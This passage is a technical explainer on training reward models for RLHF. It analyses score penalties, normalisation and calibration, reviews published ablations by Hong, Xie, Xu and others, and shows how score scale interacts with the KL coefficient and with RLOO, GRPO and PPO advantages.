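The added terms discourage the scores of preferred responses from rising above 2.5 and those of rejected responses from falling below −2.5, but they keep scores much closer to zero than those limits suggest. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a⁺ = 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83 and a⁻ ≈ −0.83, for a margin of 1.67 and a fitted probability of 84%. Peng and colleagues report that the fitted probabilities matched the observed accuracy better than those of a plain reward model, which would be expected if the plain model was overconfident.

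### Pushing scores away from zero

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, made the opposite choice. They trained a reward model for Eurus, a family of language models specialised in mathematics, code and logic. For pairs from their own reasoning data they used

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻)

and for other data sets the plain pairwise loss. The new terms push preferred scores above zero and rejected scores below it. They have the same form as the harm labels in the Safe RLHF cost model, and they fix the zero point for the same reason. Scores of 102 and 101 would now cost about 101, because the rejected response is far on the wrong side of zero.

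The extra terms in the Eurus loss also enlarge the scores. When the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores −3, the plain Bradley-Terry loss gives each score a gradient of magnitude 0.0025. The extra terms add 0.047, making the gradient about twenty times larger. Late in training on a single pair, the margin grows like 2 log t, where t is training time, which is twice the rate under the plain loss.

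Their reason came from training language models directly on preferences. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method, the implicit reward of the preferred response fell during training, though that of the rejected response fell further. Under two other methods, the preferred response's reward rose. Across the three models, higher final rewards for preferred responses went with better performance. Yuan and colleagues suggested that relative scores are enough for ordinary chat, where many answers can be good, but that raising the scores of correct answers matters more in reasoning problems, which have few correct answers and many wrong ones.

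That argument doesn't carry over easily to a separate reward model. In DPO the reward measures how much more likely the language model has become to write a response, so a falling reward for a correct answer means the model is becoming less likely to write it. A separate reward model's zero point has no such meaning. A better argument for the loss is that whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on what it's paired with. The added terms train the model on each answer's correctness, while the pairwise loss uses only the comparison between the two answers.

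They did run the ablation. The figures are accuracies on RewardBench for their seven-billion-parameter reward model:

| Loss on the reasoning data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise and added terms | 96.5% | 65.3% | 80.7% | 87.0% |
| Pairwise only | 96.4% | 59.9% | 79.5% | 77.5% |
| Added terms only | 96.8% | 58.5% | 83.8% | 84.2% |

A gain of 9.5 points on reasoning is large, and the reward model needed both parts of the loss to do well on hard chat. But these results aren't evidence that large scores are good in themselves, because the added terms change the scale, the offset and the information in the labels together, and the table doesn't show the effect of each change separately.

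### Normalising scores during training and afterwards

A loss could remove the incentive to enlarge scores by dividing each margin by the standard deviation of all the scores in the batch. Multiplying every score by ten would then leave the loss unchanged, so the loss would not determine the scale of the scores, just as it does not determine their offset. The root-mean-square of the normalised margins can't exceed 2, and a margin of 2 corresponds to a preference probability of 88%, so even perfectly consistent data could not produce extreme confidence across the batch.

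*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length to counter a bias towards long responses. It found no gain and leaves the step out of its default recipe. One possible problem is that the direction of the correction depends on the score's sign. If responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have a raw score of 10, the division gives them 2.2 and 1.4, which favours the shorter one. If both have a raw score of −10, they get −2.2 and −1.4, which favours the longer one. Centring the scores on zero would make about half of them negative, and the division would then favour length among those responses.

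Many developers leave training alone and correct the scores afterwards. They score a reference set of responses, take its mean and standard deviation, and use

corrected score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Subtracting a reference set's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation gives that set a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but it does not make scores comparable across different kinds of prompt. Suppose coding answers average 4, factual answers average 0, each group has a standard deviation of 1, and the reference set is half and half. The overall mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so after normalisation coding answers average 0.89 and factual answers −0.89. Peng and colleagues warn that such differences persist through normalisation, and that a policy may then copy the style of coding answers into factual ones.

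Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt removes that offset. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) adds a constant for each prompt that brings the average score close to zero, and says this can help stabilize training across prompts.

Dividing the scores by a constant after training also shrinks every margin by the same factor, whereas a squared-score penalty mostly shrinks the large ones. Suppose a reward model gives one pair a well-judged margin of 1.10 and another an overconfident margin of 10. Dividing by 5 reduces the second margin to 2, but it also reduces the first to 0.22, which lowers a correct prediction of 75% to 55%.

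The correction also cannot fix a bad ranking, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves the margins unchanged, and dividing by a positive number never changes a margin's sign. If the reward model scores the worse of two responses 5 points higher and the standard deviation is 2.5, the worse response still scores 2 points higher after the correction.

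## Does a penalty help on unseen data?

Dai and colleagues added the squared-score penalty partly to improve generalisation, and Hong and colleagues proposed the batch-mean penalty for much the same purpose. The case for expecting better accuracy on new responses combines four claims:

1. The pairwise logistic loss makes scores grow during training.
2. Larger scores make the reward model overconfident.
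3. An overconfident reward model orders new responses less accurately.
4. A penalty on the scores prevents this.

The claim that overconfidence leads to worse ordering needs the most support, because multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes which of two responses scores higher. Two reward models that differ only in scale are therefore equally accurate, even if one has margins ten times too large. A penalty can improve accuracy only if it changes how the trained model orders some responses.

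### Growing scores and overconfidence

Hong and colleagues measured hidden states and found that scores grow even within one pass through the data. The distance between preferred and rejected responses also varied more from pair to pair as training went on, with more pairs whose responses were very far apart.

Growth in the scale of the scores can easily make a reward model overconfident. Suppose a model orders 65% of new pairs correctly and gives every pair a margin of size 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its confidence is 95% on every pair. Its average loss is 1.10, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every response the same score. Dividing all the scores by 4.8 would lower its confidence to 65% and its loss to 0.65, but its accuracy would still be 65%. So if excess scale is the only problem, developers can fix it after training by choosing the divisor that gives the lowest loss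 on held-out pairs.

There is little direct evidence on how overconfident reward models are. Hong and colleagues didn't measure it. They took the idea from work on classifiers with many classes, in which large outputs went with overconfidence. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On RewardBench, the error was 10.6% for a method that predicts probabilities for grades of quality, 5.2% for that method with an additional training technique, and 26.7% for the baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B. The baseline is a general language model, so the comparison doesn't show how well a reward model trained on the pairwise loss is calibrated.

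A reward model's probabilities can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to scale. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) builds on a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on something the model can't observe, such as who is asking, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average chance of winning rather than their average utility. Suppose 60% of users value response A 3 points above B, and 40% value B 10 points above A. A wins 57% of comparisons, so the fit puts A ahead by 0.29, although B's average utility is 2.2 points higher. A penalty would shrink A's lead but not reverse it.

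### More than one pass through the data

Training for longer gives a rough test of whether overconfidence makes a reward model worse at ranking responses. Scores on the training pairs can grow with each further pass over the data, so if that growth harms ranking, accuracy on new pairs should fall.

OpenAI's developers reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that several passes quickly overfitted their reward model, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". But that loss can rise without any change in the order of responses, as the example with margins of 3 shows. Measurements of accuracy over a few passes are less alarming:

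- In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the training loss dropped sharply after each pass, a sign that the models had memorised the pairs. Accuracy on new pairs was best after one pass, at 65% on one data set and 72% on another, and slightly lower after three. Longer runs gave substantially worse validation scores.
- For *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how response length affects RLHF, the researchers trained some reward models for five passes and found no significant fall in accuracy.
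- Yang and colleagues found two passes sufficient, and a third no better, when they trained only a small set of added weights. They kept to one pass when training the whole network, which they considered more prone to overfitting.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also cites several recent projects that got strong results with two or more passes.

The clearest exception is *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses. Its developers found that a second pass over the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance", which they attribute to memorisation. They trained with soft labels, which give the preferred response a target probability below 1. Even for their most confident label, 0.999, the best margin is finite, at about 6.9. If the collapse occurred with these labels, limiting the best margin wasn't enough to prevent it.

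A squared-score penalty does little to discourage memorisation. If the reward model gives a wrongly labelled pair a margin of −1, fitting the label perfectly would reduce the plain loss by 1.31. With a penalty of μ = 0.01, the best margin is 3.91, and moving to it reduces the penalised loss by 1.26. The incentive to memorise the mistake is therefore only about 4% smaller.

Zhu and colleagues tried to deal with memorisation by gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predictions. They also designed a second version that weights each pair by the model's confidence. In theory, this version better preserves the true preference probabilities when data are unlimited. But in preliminary experiments it did worse than the first version, and the reward model still overfitted.

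### Hong and colleagues' four test sets

The most extensive evidence for a penalty comes from Hong and colleagues. They trained reward models from four language models with one to three billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, using four random seeds for each. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges.

The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public data set in which each prompt has four responses from a pool of 17 language models. For each of 51,200 prompts, Hong and colleagues picked two responses at random and used ArmoRM to decide which was better. They then tested the reward models on four kinds of data:

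- the other two responses to the training prompts
- new prompts, with responses from the same 17 models
- the training prompts, with responses from four models outside the pool
- new prompts, with responses from those four models.

The reported results for the last three are values of Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order. The table gives every result as the percentage of pairs in the right order, averaged over the four language models. The batch-mean penalty had a coefficient of λ = 0.001.

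| Loss | Training prompts, same models | New prompts, same models | Training prompts, new models | New prompts, new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss with batch-mean penalty | 84.0 | 84.1 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| Plain pairwise loss | 83.8 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Hinge loss | 83.6 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Eurus loss | 82.9 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 |
| Normalised margin | 81.0 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 74.7 |

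The penalised models beat the plain ones in 15 of 16 comparisons and lost the other by 0.02 points. This is hard to explain by chance alone, although the comparisons aren't independent. The gains were small, at most 1.2 points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained less than 0.1 points on every test. The larger model in each family gained more, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit grows with size, but two sizes per family are weak evidence for a trend.

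The penalty also did little to reduce the biggest problem in the table, the drop in accuracy on responses from unfamiliar models. On new prompts, reward models trained without the penalty lost 5.3 points of accuracy when the responses came from unfamiliar models, and those trained with it lost 5.1.

#### What the other losses suggest

The hinge loss, which stops widening a margin once it reaches a target, beat the plain loss in only five of the 16 comparisons and was slightly worse on average. This suggests that large scores are not the main cause of poor accuracy, because if they were, a loss that limits them should do well.

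The normalised loss goes further. It divides each margin by the combined size of the two scores:

−log σ( (r⁺ − r⁻) / √(r⁺² + r⁻²) )

Multiplying both scores by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so it does not reward larger scores. The fraction is largest, at √2, when the two scores are equal and opposite, so the loss pushes each pair of scores to centre on zero and never gives a preference probability above about 80%. It came last on every test, 2.5 to 3.7 points behind the plain loss. Hong and colleagues conclude that the size of the hidden state carries useful information and that a gentle penalty works better than full normalisation.

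Poor tuning is another possible reason. The gradient of the normalised loss is inversely proportional to the size of the scores, so a learning rate that suits the plain loss may not suit this one. Hong and colleagues list one learning rate for each model size and no separate rates for particular losses.

The Eurus loss, which enlarges margins, did worse than the plain loss in all 16 comparisons, as Hong and colleagues had predicted. But in this data set, the better of two poor answers to one prompt may be worse than the weaker of two good answers to another. The Eurus loss pushes the score of the poor answer above zero and the score of the good one below it, which teaches the model to rank them in the wrong order. This could explain the lower accuracy even if score size played no part.

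#### Hidden-state norms

Hong and colleagues argue that the plain loss makes the norms (lengths) of hidden states vary too much. In their plots, the norms for models trained with the plain loss spread out and shift from one test set to another, while those for penalised models stay in a steadier range.

However, the norms vary little relative to their size. For the larger Qwen model, the plotted values lie roughly between 174 and 186. A score is the length of the head's weight vector times the norm of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The weight vector's length is about 1, so a score of 2 at a norm of 180 requires a cosine of about 0.011. Changing the norm from 174 to 186 at that angle moves the score from 1.93 to 2.07, whereas raising the cosine by another 0.011 doubles it. Differences in norm alone could therefore reorder only responses with nearly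 equal scores. The spread in norms looks more like a by-product of how the plain model represents responses than the cause of its errors.

### Style and substance on RM-Bench

Hong and colleagues also trained eight-billion-parameter models with different coefficients and tested them on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses separately from their quality. The better response has the more appealing style in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the worse response has the more appealing style in hard ones.

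| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Accuracy rises by 7.9 points on hard comparisons but falls by 6.5 on easy ones and 1.5 on normal ones, so the overall score hardly changes. The reward model with the largest coefficient relies less on style, which helps when style is misleading and hurts when it is a good guide. Rescaling the scores can't produce changes this large, so the two models have learned different functions. Whether the new one is better depends on how often style is misleading in practice. Hong and colleagues cite a finding from the RM-Bench paper that accuracy on hard comparisons best predicts how well a policy performs, while accuracy on easy ones predicts almost nothing. If that holds generally,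 the gain on hard comparisons is worth the loss on easy ones.

The model in the first row is a checkpoint that the Skywork team trained and released, so it isn't a proper control: its training may have differed in more than the penalty. The other three rows are better evidence because Hong and colleagues trained those models. Across them, hard accuracy rises by 7.8 points as λ goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, nearly the same as the rise from the Skywork model. Using the released checkpoint as a baseline therefore probably didn't distort the result much.

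This strong response to λ would make more sense if the code uses the gradient printed in the paper, which is the gradient of the squared-score penalty, rather than the loss printed there.

The effective-rank comparison depends more on the released checkpoint. Effective rank measures how many directions a set of hidden states uses. The singular values measure the spread along each direction. Dividing them by their sum gives each direction's share, and effective rank is e raised to the entropy of those shares. Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4.

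| Reward model | Effective rank on training data | Effective rank on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Released Skywork model | 23.34 | 33.76 |
| Model with batch-mean penalty | 33.45 | 33.59 |

Hong and colleagues interpret the 45% rise in the first row as overfitting, because the hidden states occupy fewer directions on data that the model has seen. That is plausible, but the two models have almost the same effective rank on new data and differ only on the training data. A longer training schedule or a higher learning rate at Skywork could also have lowered the effective rank on the training data.

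### Two tests of the pair-sum penalty

By contrast, *BaseReward*, the study of reward models for images and text, found in an ablation that accuracy declined on various measures as the weight of the pair-sum penalty rose from 0 to 0.1. The ablation used a language model with seven billion parameters and a two-layer head, trained on about 200,000 pairs. The final recipe omits the penalty.

This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' results, because the two penalties differ greatly in strength. Take a pair with scores of 3 and 1. The pairwise loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.12. A pair-sum penalty with λ = 0.1 pushes both down with a gradient of 0.8, nearly seven times as large. If the batch average is 2, the batch-mean penalty with λ = 0.001 pushes each score down with a gradient of only 0.002 on the same scale, 400 times weaker than the pair-sum penalty. The pair-sum penalty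 also trains the network to centre every pair around zero, while the batch-mean penalty mostly adjusts one offset for all prompts. The data differ as well, since *BaseReward* used pairs from image-and-text collections, and Hong and colleagues used only text.

*BaseReward* is evidence against routinely adding a pair-sum penalty to improve accuracy, especially with a coefficient as large as EasyDeL's default of 0.1.

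Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test in *PerSPL*, a method for learning each user's preferences from a few comparisons. Their penalty is λ times the squared mean of the two scores in a pair, which equals the pair-sum penalty with a quarter of the coefficient. They trained linear heads on frozen hidden states from an existing reward model, with and without the penalty. Both versions used the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and they repeated the comparison with five seeds.

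| Change compared with no penalty | HelpSteer2 | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs, λ = 0.01 | −0.02 ± 0.14 points | 0.00 ± 0.36 points |
| Pairwise loss on new pairs, λ = 0.01 | −0.0064 | −0.0021 |
| Pairwise loss on new pairs, λ = 1 | +0.0664 | +0.0778 |
| Loss on comparisons across prompts, λ = 0.1 | −0.159 | −0.093 |

At λ = 0.01, the penalty had no measurable effect on accuracy, and the small fall in the pairwise loss suggests that the margins were at most slightly better judged. Xu and colleagues did find a clear improvement when they compared a preferred response to one prompt with a rejected response to another. This cross-prompt loss fell in all 70 comparisons between a run with the penalty and the matching run without it.

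The paper's own method depends on comparing scores across prompts. It labels single responses as good or bad by their scores, then also trains on those labels. This extra training lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. Centring can therefore improve accuracy a good deal when a later step compares scores across prompts, even though it did not improve accuracy in ordinary training.

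#### How centring can change the order of responses

Xu and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which centring changes what a linear head learns. In one example, the head uses two features that are equally informative about which response in a pair is better. The average of the first feature varies more across prompts, with a variance of 9 compared with 1 for the second.

The plain loss gives the two features equal weight, and the head then orders 92% of pairs correctly. When it classifies single responses by whether their scores are above zero, it gets only 62% right, because the first feature mostly reflects the prompt. A penalty with a coefficient of about 0.47 cuts the first feature's weight to roughly a seventh of the second's. This raises accuracy on single responses to 68% but lowers accuracy on pairs to 87%.

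In this model, with unlimited data, the plain loss finds the best weights for ordering pairs, so centring can only make that ordering worse. Small coefficients do very little harm. Xu and colleagues prove that the gain on single responses grows in proportion to λ, while the increase in pairwise loss grows only with λ². The same trade-off may explain *BaseReward*'s decline at larger coefficients. The penalty may lead the network to drop features that help order a pair but vary too much between prompts.

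The null result on accuracy does not test Hong and colleagues' claim that the penalty works by changing the hidden states, because Xu and colleagues froze those states. Training the whole network under the plain loss and each penalty, with matched seeds, would settle the question.

### The distance between two responses

Xie and colleagues attribute poor accuracy to the pairwise loss, which they say gives too little weight to pairs whose two responses have similar hidden states. Their explanation doesn't involve the size of scores. Suppose the reward model gets one pair wrong, with a margin m of −1 and hidden states 2 apart, and another pair right, with a margin of 1 and hidden states 20 apart. The size of the gradient on the head is σ(−m) times the distance between the hidden states. This is 0.73 × 2 = 1.5 for the first pair and 0.27 × 20 = 5.4 for the second, so the pair that the model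 already orders correctly changes the head almost four times as much.

They derive a similar upper bound for the rest of the network and check the effect directly. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient still grows strongly with distance. On RewardBench, pairs that test reasoning have the smallest distances and the weakest gradients of any category, which makes sense because the two answers may differ by a single mistake.

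Their remedy, NormBT, gives more weight to pairs with similar hidden states. The table shows each accuracy on RewardBench first without NormBT, then with it.

| Language model | Training data | Average | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Unified-Feedback | 72.3% → 73.6% | 75.4% → 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Unified-Feedback | 75.2% → 77.0% | 71.7% → 76.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Skywork | 78.6% → 80.1% | 77.5% → 80.7% |
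| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Skywork | 80.3% → 81.5% | 67.1% → 74.6% |

With five seeds on a smaller data set, the average gain was 1.5 points (standard error 0.6), and the gain on reasoning was 5.2 points (standard error 2.1). The additional correct answers were concentrated among pairs with similar hidden states, as the explanation predicts.

NormBT does not limit the scores, so these gains show that a reward model can become more accurate without any control on score size. In an experiment that bears on Hong and colleagues' account of hidden-state norms, Xie and colleagues added layer normalisation, which makes the norms nearly equal. The average accuracy stayed at 72.25%. If uneven norms were the main source of error, evening them out should have helped. However, the experiment covered only one model and one data set, and layer normalisation may have side effects.

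Both explanations could be partly right. In both, distances between hidden states grow during training, which could inflate the scores and also skew the weighting of pairs. Xie and colleagues didn't compare NormBT with any score penalty or combine it with one. They also trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas most developers use Adam. Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch, but pairs with distant hidden states would still dominate within the batch, so the bias would probably persist in some form.

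Label smoothing also limits margins, and the results for it conflict. At a rate of 0.1, where the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20, Xie and colleagues found that average RewardBench accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.0% for Gemma and from 75.2% to 74.4% for Llama. *GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model that generates its choice as text. For that model, the same rate gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar data, 85.1%. The best rate on familiar data was around 0.01, and rates above 0.1 lowered accuracy on both kinds of data. A limit on margins may help more when the test data differ from the training data, but the two experiments used very different reward models, which could also explain the contrast.

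### From accuracy to a better policy

Accuracy on pairs is only a rough guide to what developers want. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Validation loss may be no better. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the small reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did.

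Hong and colleagues therefore also trained policies with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. In the first experiment, the policy had 1.5 billion parameters and the reward models had 3 billion. The policy's ArmoRM score kept improving with the penalised reward model but stagnated in the second half of training with the plain one.

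The second experiment used the eight-billion-parameter reward models and measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a policy's responses with reference responses. The win rate is corrected for length.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained on the released Skywork model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained on the penalised model, λ = 0.001 | 1,337 | 9.02% |

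The shorter responses are the more impressive result. They fit the RM-Bench finding that the penalised model relies less on style, since length is a feature of style that reward models tend to favour. The win rate rose by only 0.61 points, which Hong and colleagues describe as a 7% increase. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate near 9% is about one point, and chance could easily account for the difference. The comparison again uses the Skywork checkpoint, so differences in how the two teams trained their reward models could have contributed to either result.

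*SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for video generation, gives a more direct reason to look beyond accuracy. It compared the plain pairwise loss with a version that also learns from pairs of equally good videos. The two reward models were about equally accurate, but the one trained with the plain loss put larger gaps between the scores of the best videos, and the video generator trained on it performed worse.

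## What score size does in reinforcement learning

Shrinking a reward model's scores can change how far reinforcement learning moves the policy, because training balances the scores against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many algorithms rescale the scores before using them, so how much of this effect remains depends on the algorithm.

### Scores and the KL coefficient

For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL charge maximises the average of

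r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

over the responses y that the policy π writes. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

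β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. Z doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is π*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same solution with τ in place of β.

Adding a constant C to every score multiplies e^(r/β) and Z by the same factor, e^(C/β), so the offset cancels. The scale does not cancel. Scores enter the formula only as r/β, so halving every score gives the same optimal policy as doubling β. The equivalence covers the whole objective, because

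average of r/2 − β KL = ½ (average of r − 2β KL)

and the factor of ½ doesn't change which of two policies is better.

For a one-sided label, the best margin is 3.91 under a squared-score penalty of 0.01 and 5.83 under a penalty of 0.001. With β = 1, the first margin multiplies the odds of the better response by e^3.91 ≈ 50, and the second multiplies them by about 340. If the starting model writes the better response 20% of the time and the worse one 80%, the optimal policy writes the better one 93% of the time with the stronger penalty and 99% with the weaker one. A developer could also reach 99% with the reward model trained under the stronger penalty by lowering β to 0.67.

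A squared-score penalty differs slightly from a larger β, though, because it mostly shrinks large margins, whereas a larger β weakens the effect of every margin by the same factor.

#### Small coefficients and short runs

Most published recipes use a β far below 1. At β = 0.05, the two margins multiply the odds by about 10³⁴ and 10⁵⁰, so both optimal policies almost never produce the worse response. Real training stops long before reaching either policy.

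A policy with only two possible responses makes the difference clear. Let θ be the logarithm of the odds of the better response, θ₀ its starting value, p the probability of the better response and m the margin. The derivative of the objective with respect to θ is

p(1 − p) [m − β(θ − θ₀)]

Training converges when θ − θ₀ = m/β, which agrees with the formula for π*. Suppose that training stops earlier, when the odds have grown by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, so θ − θ₀ = 2. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty has then reduced the push by only 0.1, from 3.91 to 3.81 or from 5.83 to 5.73, so it hardly matters in either case. The larger margin still gives a gradient about 1.5 times as large, but Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which removes most of that difference if all gradients grow by the same factor.

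The equivalence between scale and β therefore matters most when β is large or training is long. In a short run with a small β, multiplying every score by the same constant may have little effect, even without normalisation.

### Where the scale and the offset drop out

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so neither affects which response it picks. Reinforcement-learning algorithms differ in what they remove. Most turn each score into an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

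RLOO, the algorithm that Hong and colleagues used to train their policies, computes each response's advantage by taking its score and subtracting the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. This removes any offset C(x) that depends only on the prompt, so centring the reward model beforehand has no direct effect on the advantages. The subtraction doesn't remove the scale of the scores, so halving every score halves every advantage.

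Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also removes the scale. For a group of responses to one prompt, it computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 give the same advantages, and so do scores of 101, 102, 103 and 106.

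Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the scale of the scores matters again. The advantage is then the score minus the group mean, which for a group of G responses is (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, remove the scale of reward scores twice. Before training a policy, they score the starting model's responses to all the training prompts with each reward model, then use the mean and standard deviation to standardise that reward model's scores so that different reward models are comparable. During training, they subtract the group mean and then normalise with statistics from the whole batch.

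#### The order of operations

Whether a division removes the effect of scale on the KL trade-off depends on where the code applies the KL charge. Write k for the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If the code subtracts the charge first and then divides by the standard deviation, halving the scores turns r − βk into

r/2 − βk = ½ (r − 2βk)

The division removes the factor of ½, but the doubled β remains. If the code divides the scores before applying the KL penalty, their original scale does not affect the balance between the scores and the penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* avoids the issue in its main recipe by using GRPO without a KL penalty.

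PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older and still common algorithm, handles the offset less directly. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a partly written response will earn, and it computes advantages from the differences between actual and predicted rewards. This removes the offset once the critic has learned it. If the critic starts by predicting 0 when all the scores lie near 10, its squared errors are initially about 100, and nearly every response gets a positive advantage until the critic learns the offset. Centring the scores could help during this phase. Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, which is common, largely avoids the problem.

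### What normalisation leaves in place

Dividing scores by their standard deviation removes any factor they all share. It can't undo changes that affect some scores more than others, such as those a squared-score penalty makes. Suppose an unpenalised reward model scores four responses 0, 1, 2 and 9, and a penalty lowers only the top score, to 4. The gap between the top two scores falls from 7 to 2 while the other gaps stay at 1, and dividing by the standard deviation can't restore the original proportions.

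| Scores | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 9 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | −1.18, −0.51, 0.17, 1.52 |

The order of the four responses stays the same, but the group mean falls from 3 to 1.75, so training now encourages the response that scored 2 instead of discouraging it. Whether this helps depends on why the top response scored 9. If it was the only correct answer, compressing its score trains the policy to produce more responses like the incorrect one that scored 2. If it exploited a flaw in the reward model, compressing its score shifts some weight back to a response that didn't.

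Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the effect of an outlier score but doesn't remove it. In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.65 for a group of eight. If one response scores far above seven nearly equal ones, it gets an advantage close to 2.65 and the others get about −0.38 each, whether its lead is 10 points or 1,000. Real differences among the other seven then almost disappear from their advantages.

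The algorithms also differ in how much weight they give each prompt. For example, two responses to an arithmetic question might score 14 and 6, and two responses to a request for a poem might score 0.2 and −0.2.

| Method | Arithmetic advantages | Poem advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | ±4 | ±0.2 |
| Also divide by the group's standard deviation | ±1 | ±1 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation instead | ±1.41 | ±0.07 |

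GRPO divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, so a trivial difference between two poems counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer to an arithmetic question. Without this division, or with a division across the whole batch, the arithmetic question counts 20 times as much as the poems. A squared-score penalty reduces this ratio if it shrinks the arithmetic question's score gap by a larger factor than the poems' gap, which shifts weight towards prompts whose responses get similar scores. Under GRPO, the penalty can't change the balance between the two prompts because they already have equal weight.

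#### Deductions in fixed units

Score size also matters when developers add a rule with a fixed number of points. *Nemotron-Cascade* uses such a rule to stop its policy from mixing languages. If a prompt is entirely in English and the response contains other languages, the code replaces the response's score with the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

With a fixed deduction for mixing languages, shrinking the reward model's scores weakens the distinctions among acceptable responses, even under GRPO. Suppose seven English responses score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the lowest score in the batch is 0, and an eighth response gets −10 for mixing languages. GRPO gives the mixed response an advantage of −2.43 and the worst English response an advantage of −0.29. If the reward model's scores were half as large, the mixed response would still score −10, but the worst English response's advantage would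 be only −0.02, so training would hardly discourage it.

In a later stage, which trains the policy to follow precise instructions, the developers put both kinds of reward on a similar scale before adding them. A program checks whether the response meets constraints such as a word limit. A response that fails gets 0. One that passes gets

1 + σ(normalised reward-model score)

where the normalised score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group. Passing responses therefore get between 1 and 2, and no reward-model score, however large, can make up for breaking a constraint.

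### Low variance and slow learning

The main argument against shrinking scores comes from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the responses the current policy writes to a prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses, so it is low when the reward model gives similar scores to everything the policy is likely to write.

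Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. In the two-response policy above, the variance is p(1 − p)m², and the gradient without a KL penalty is p(1 − p)m. Both are small when the margin m is small or when the policy almost always writes the same response. With a margin of 2, for example, the gradient is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and about 0.002 when p = 0.999.

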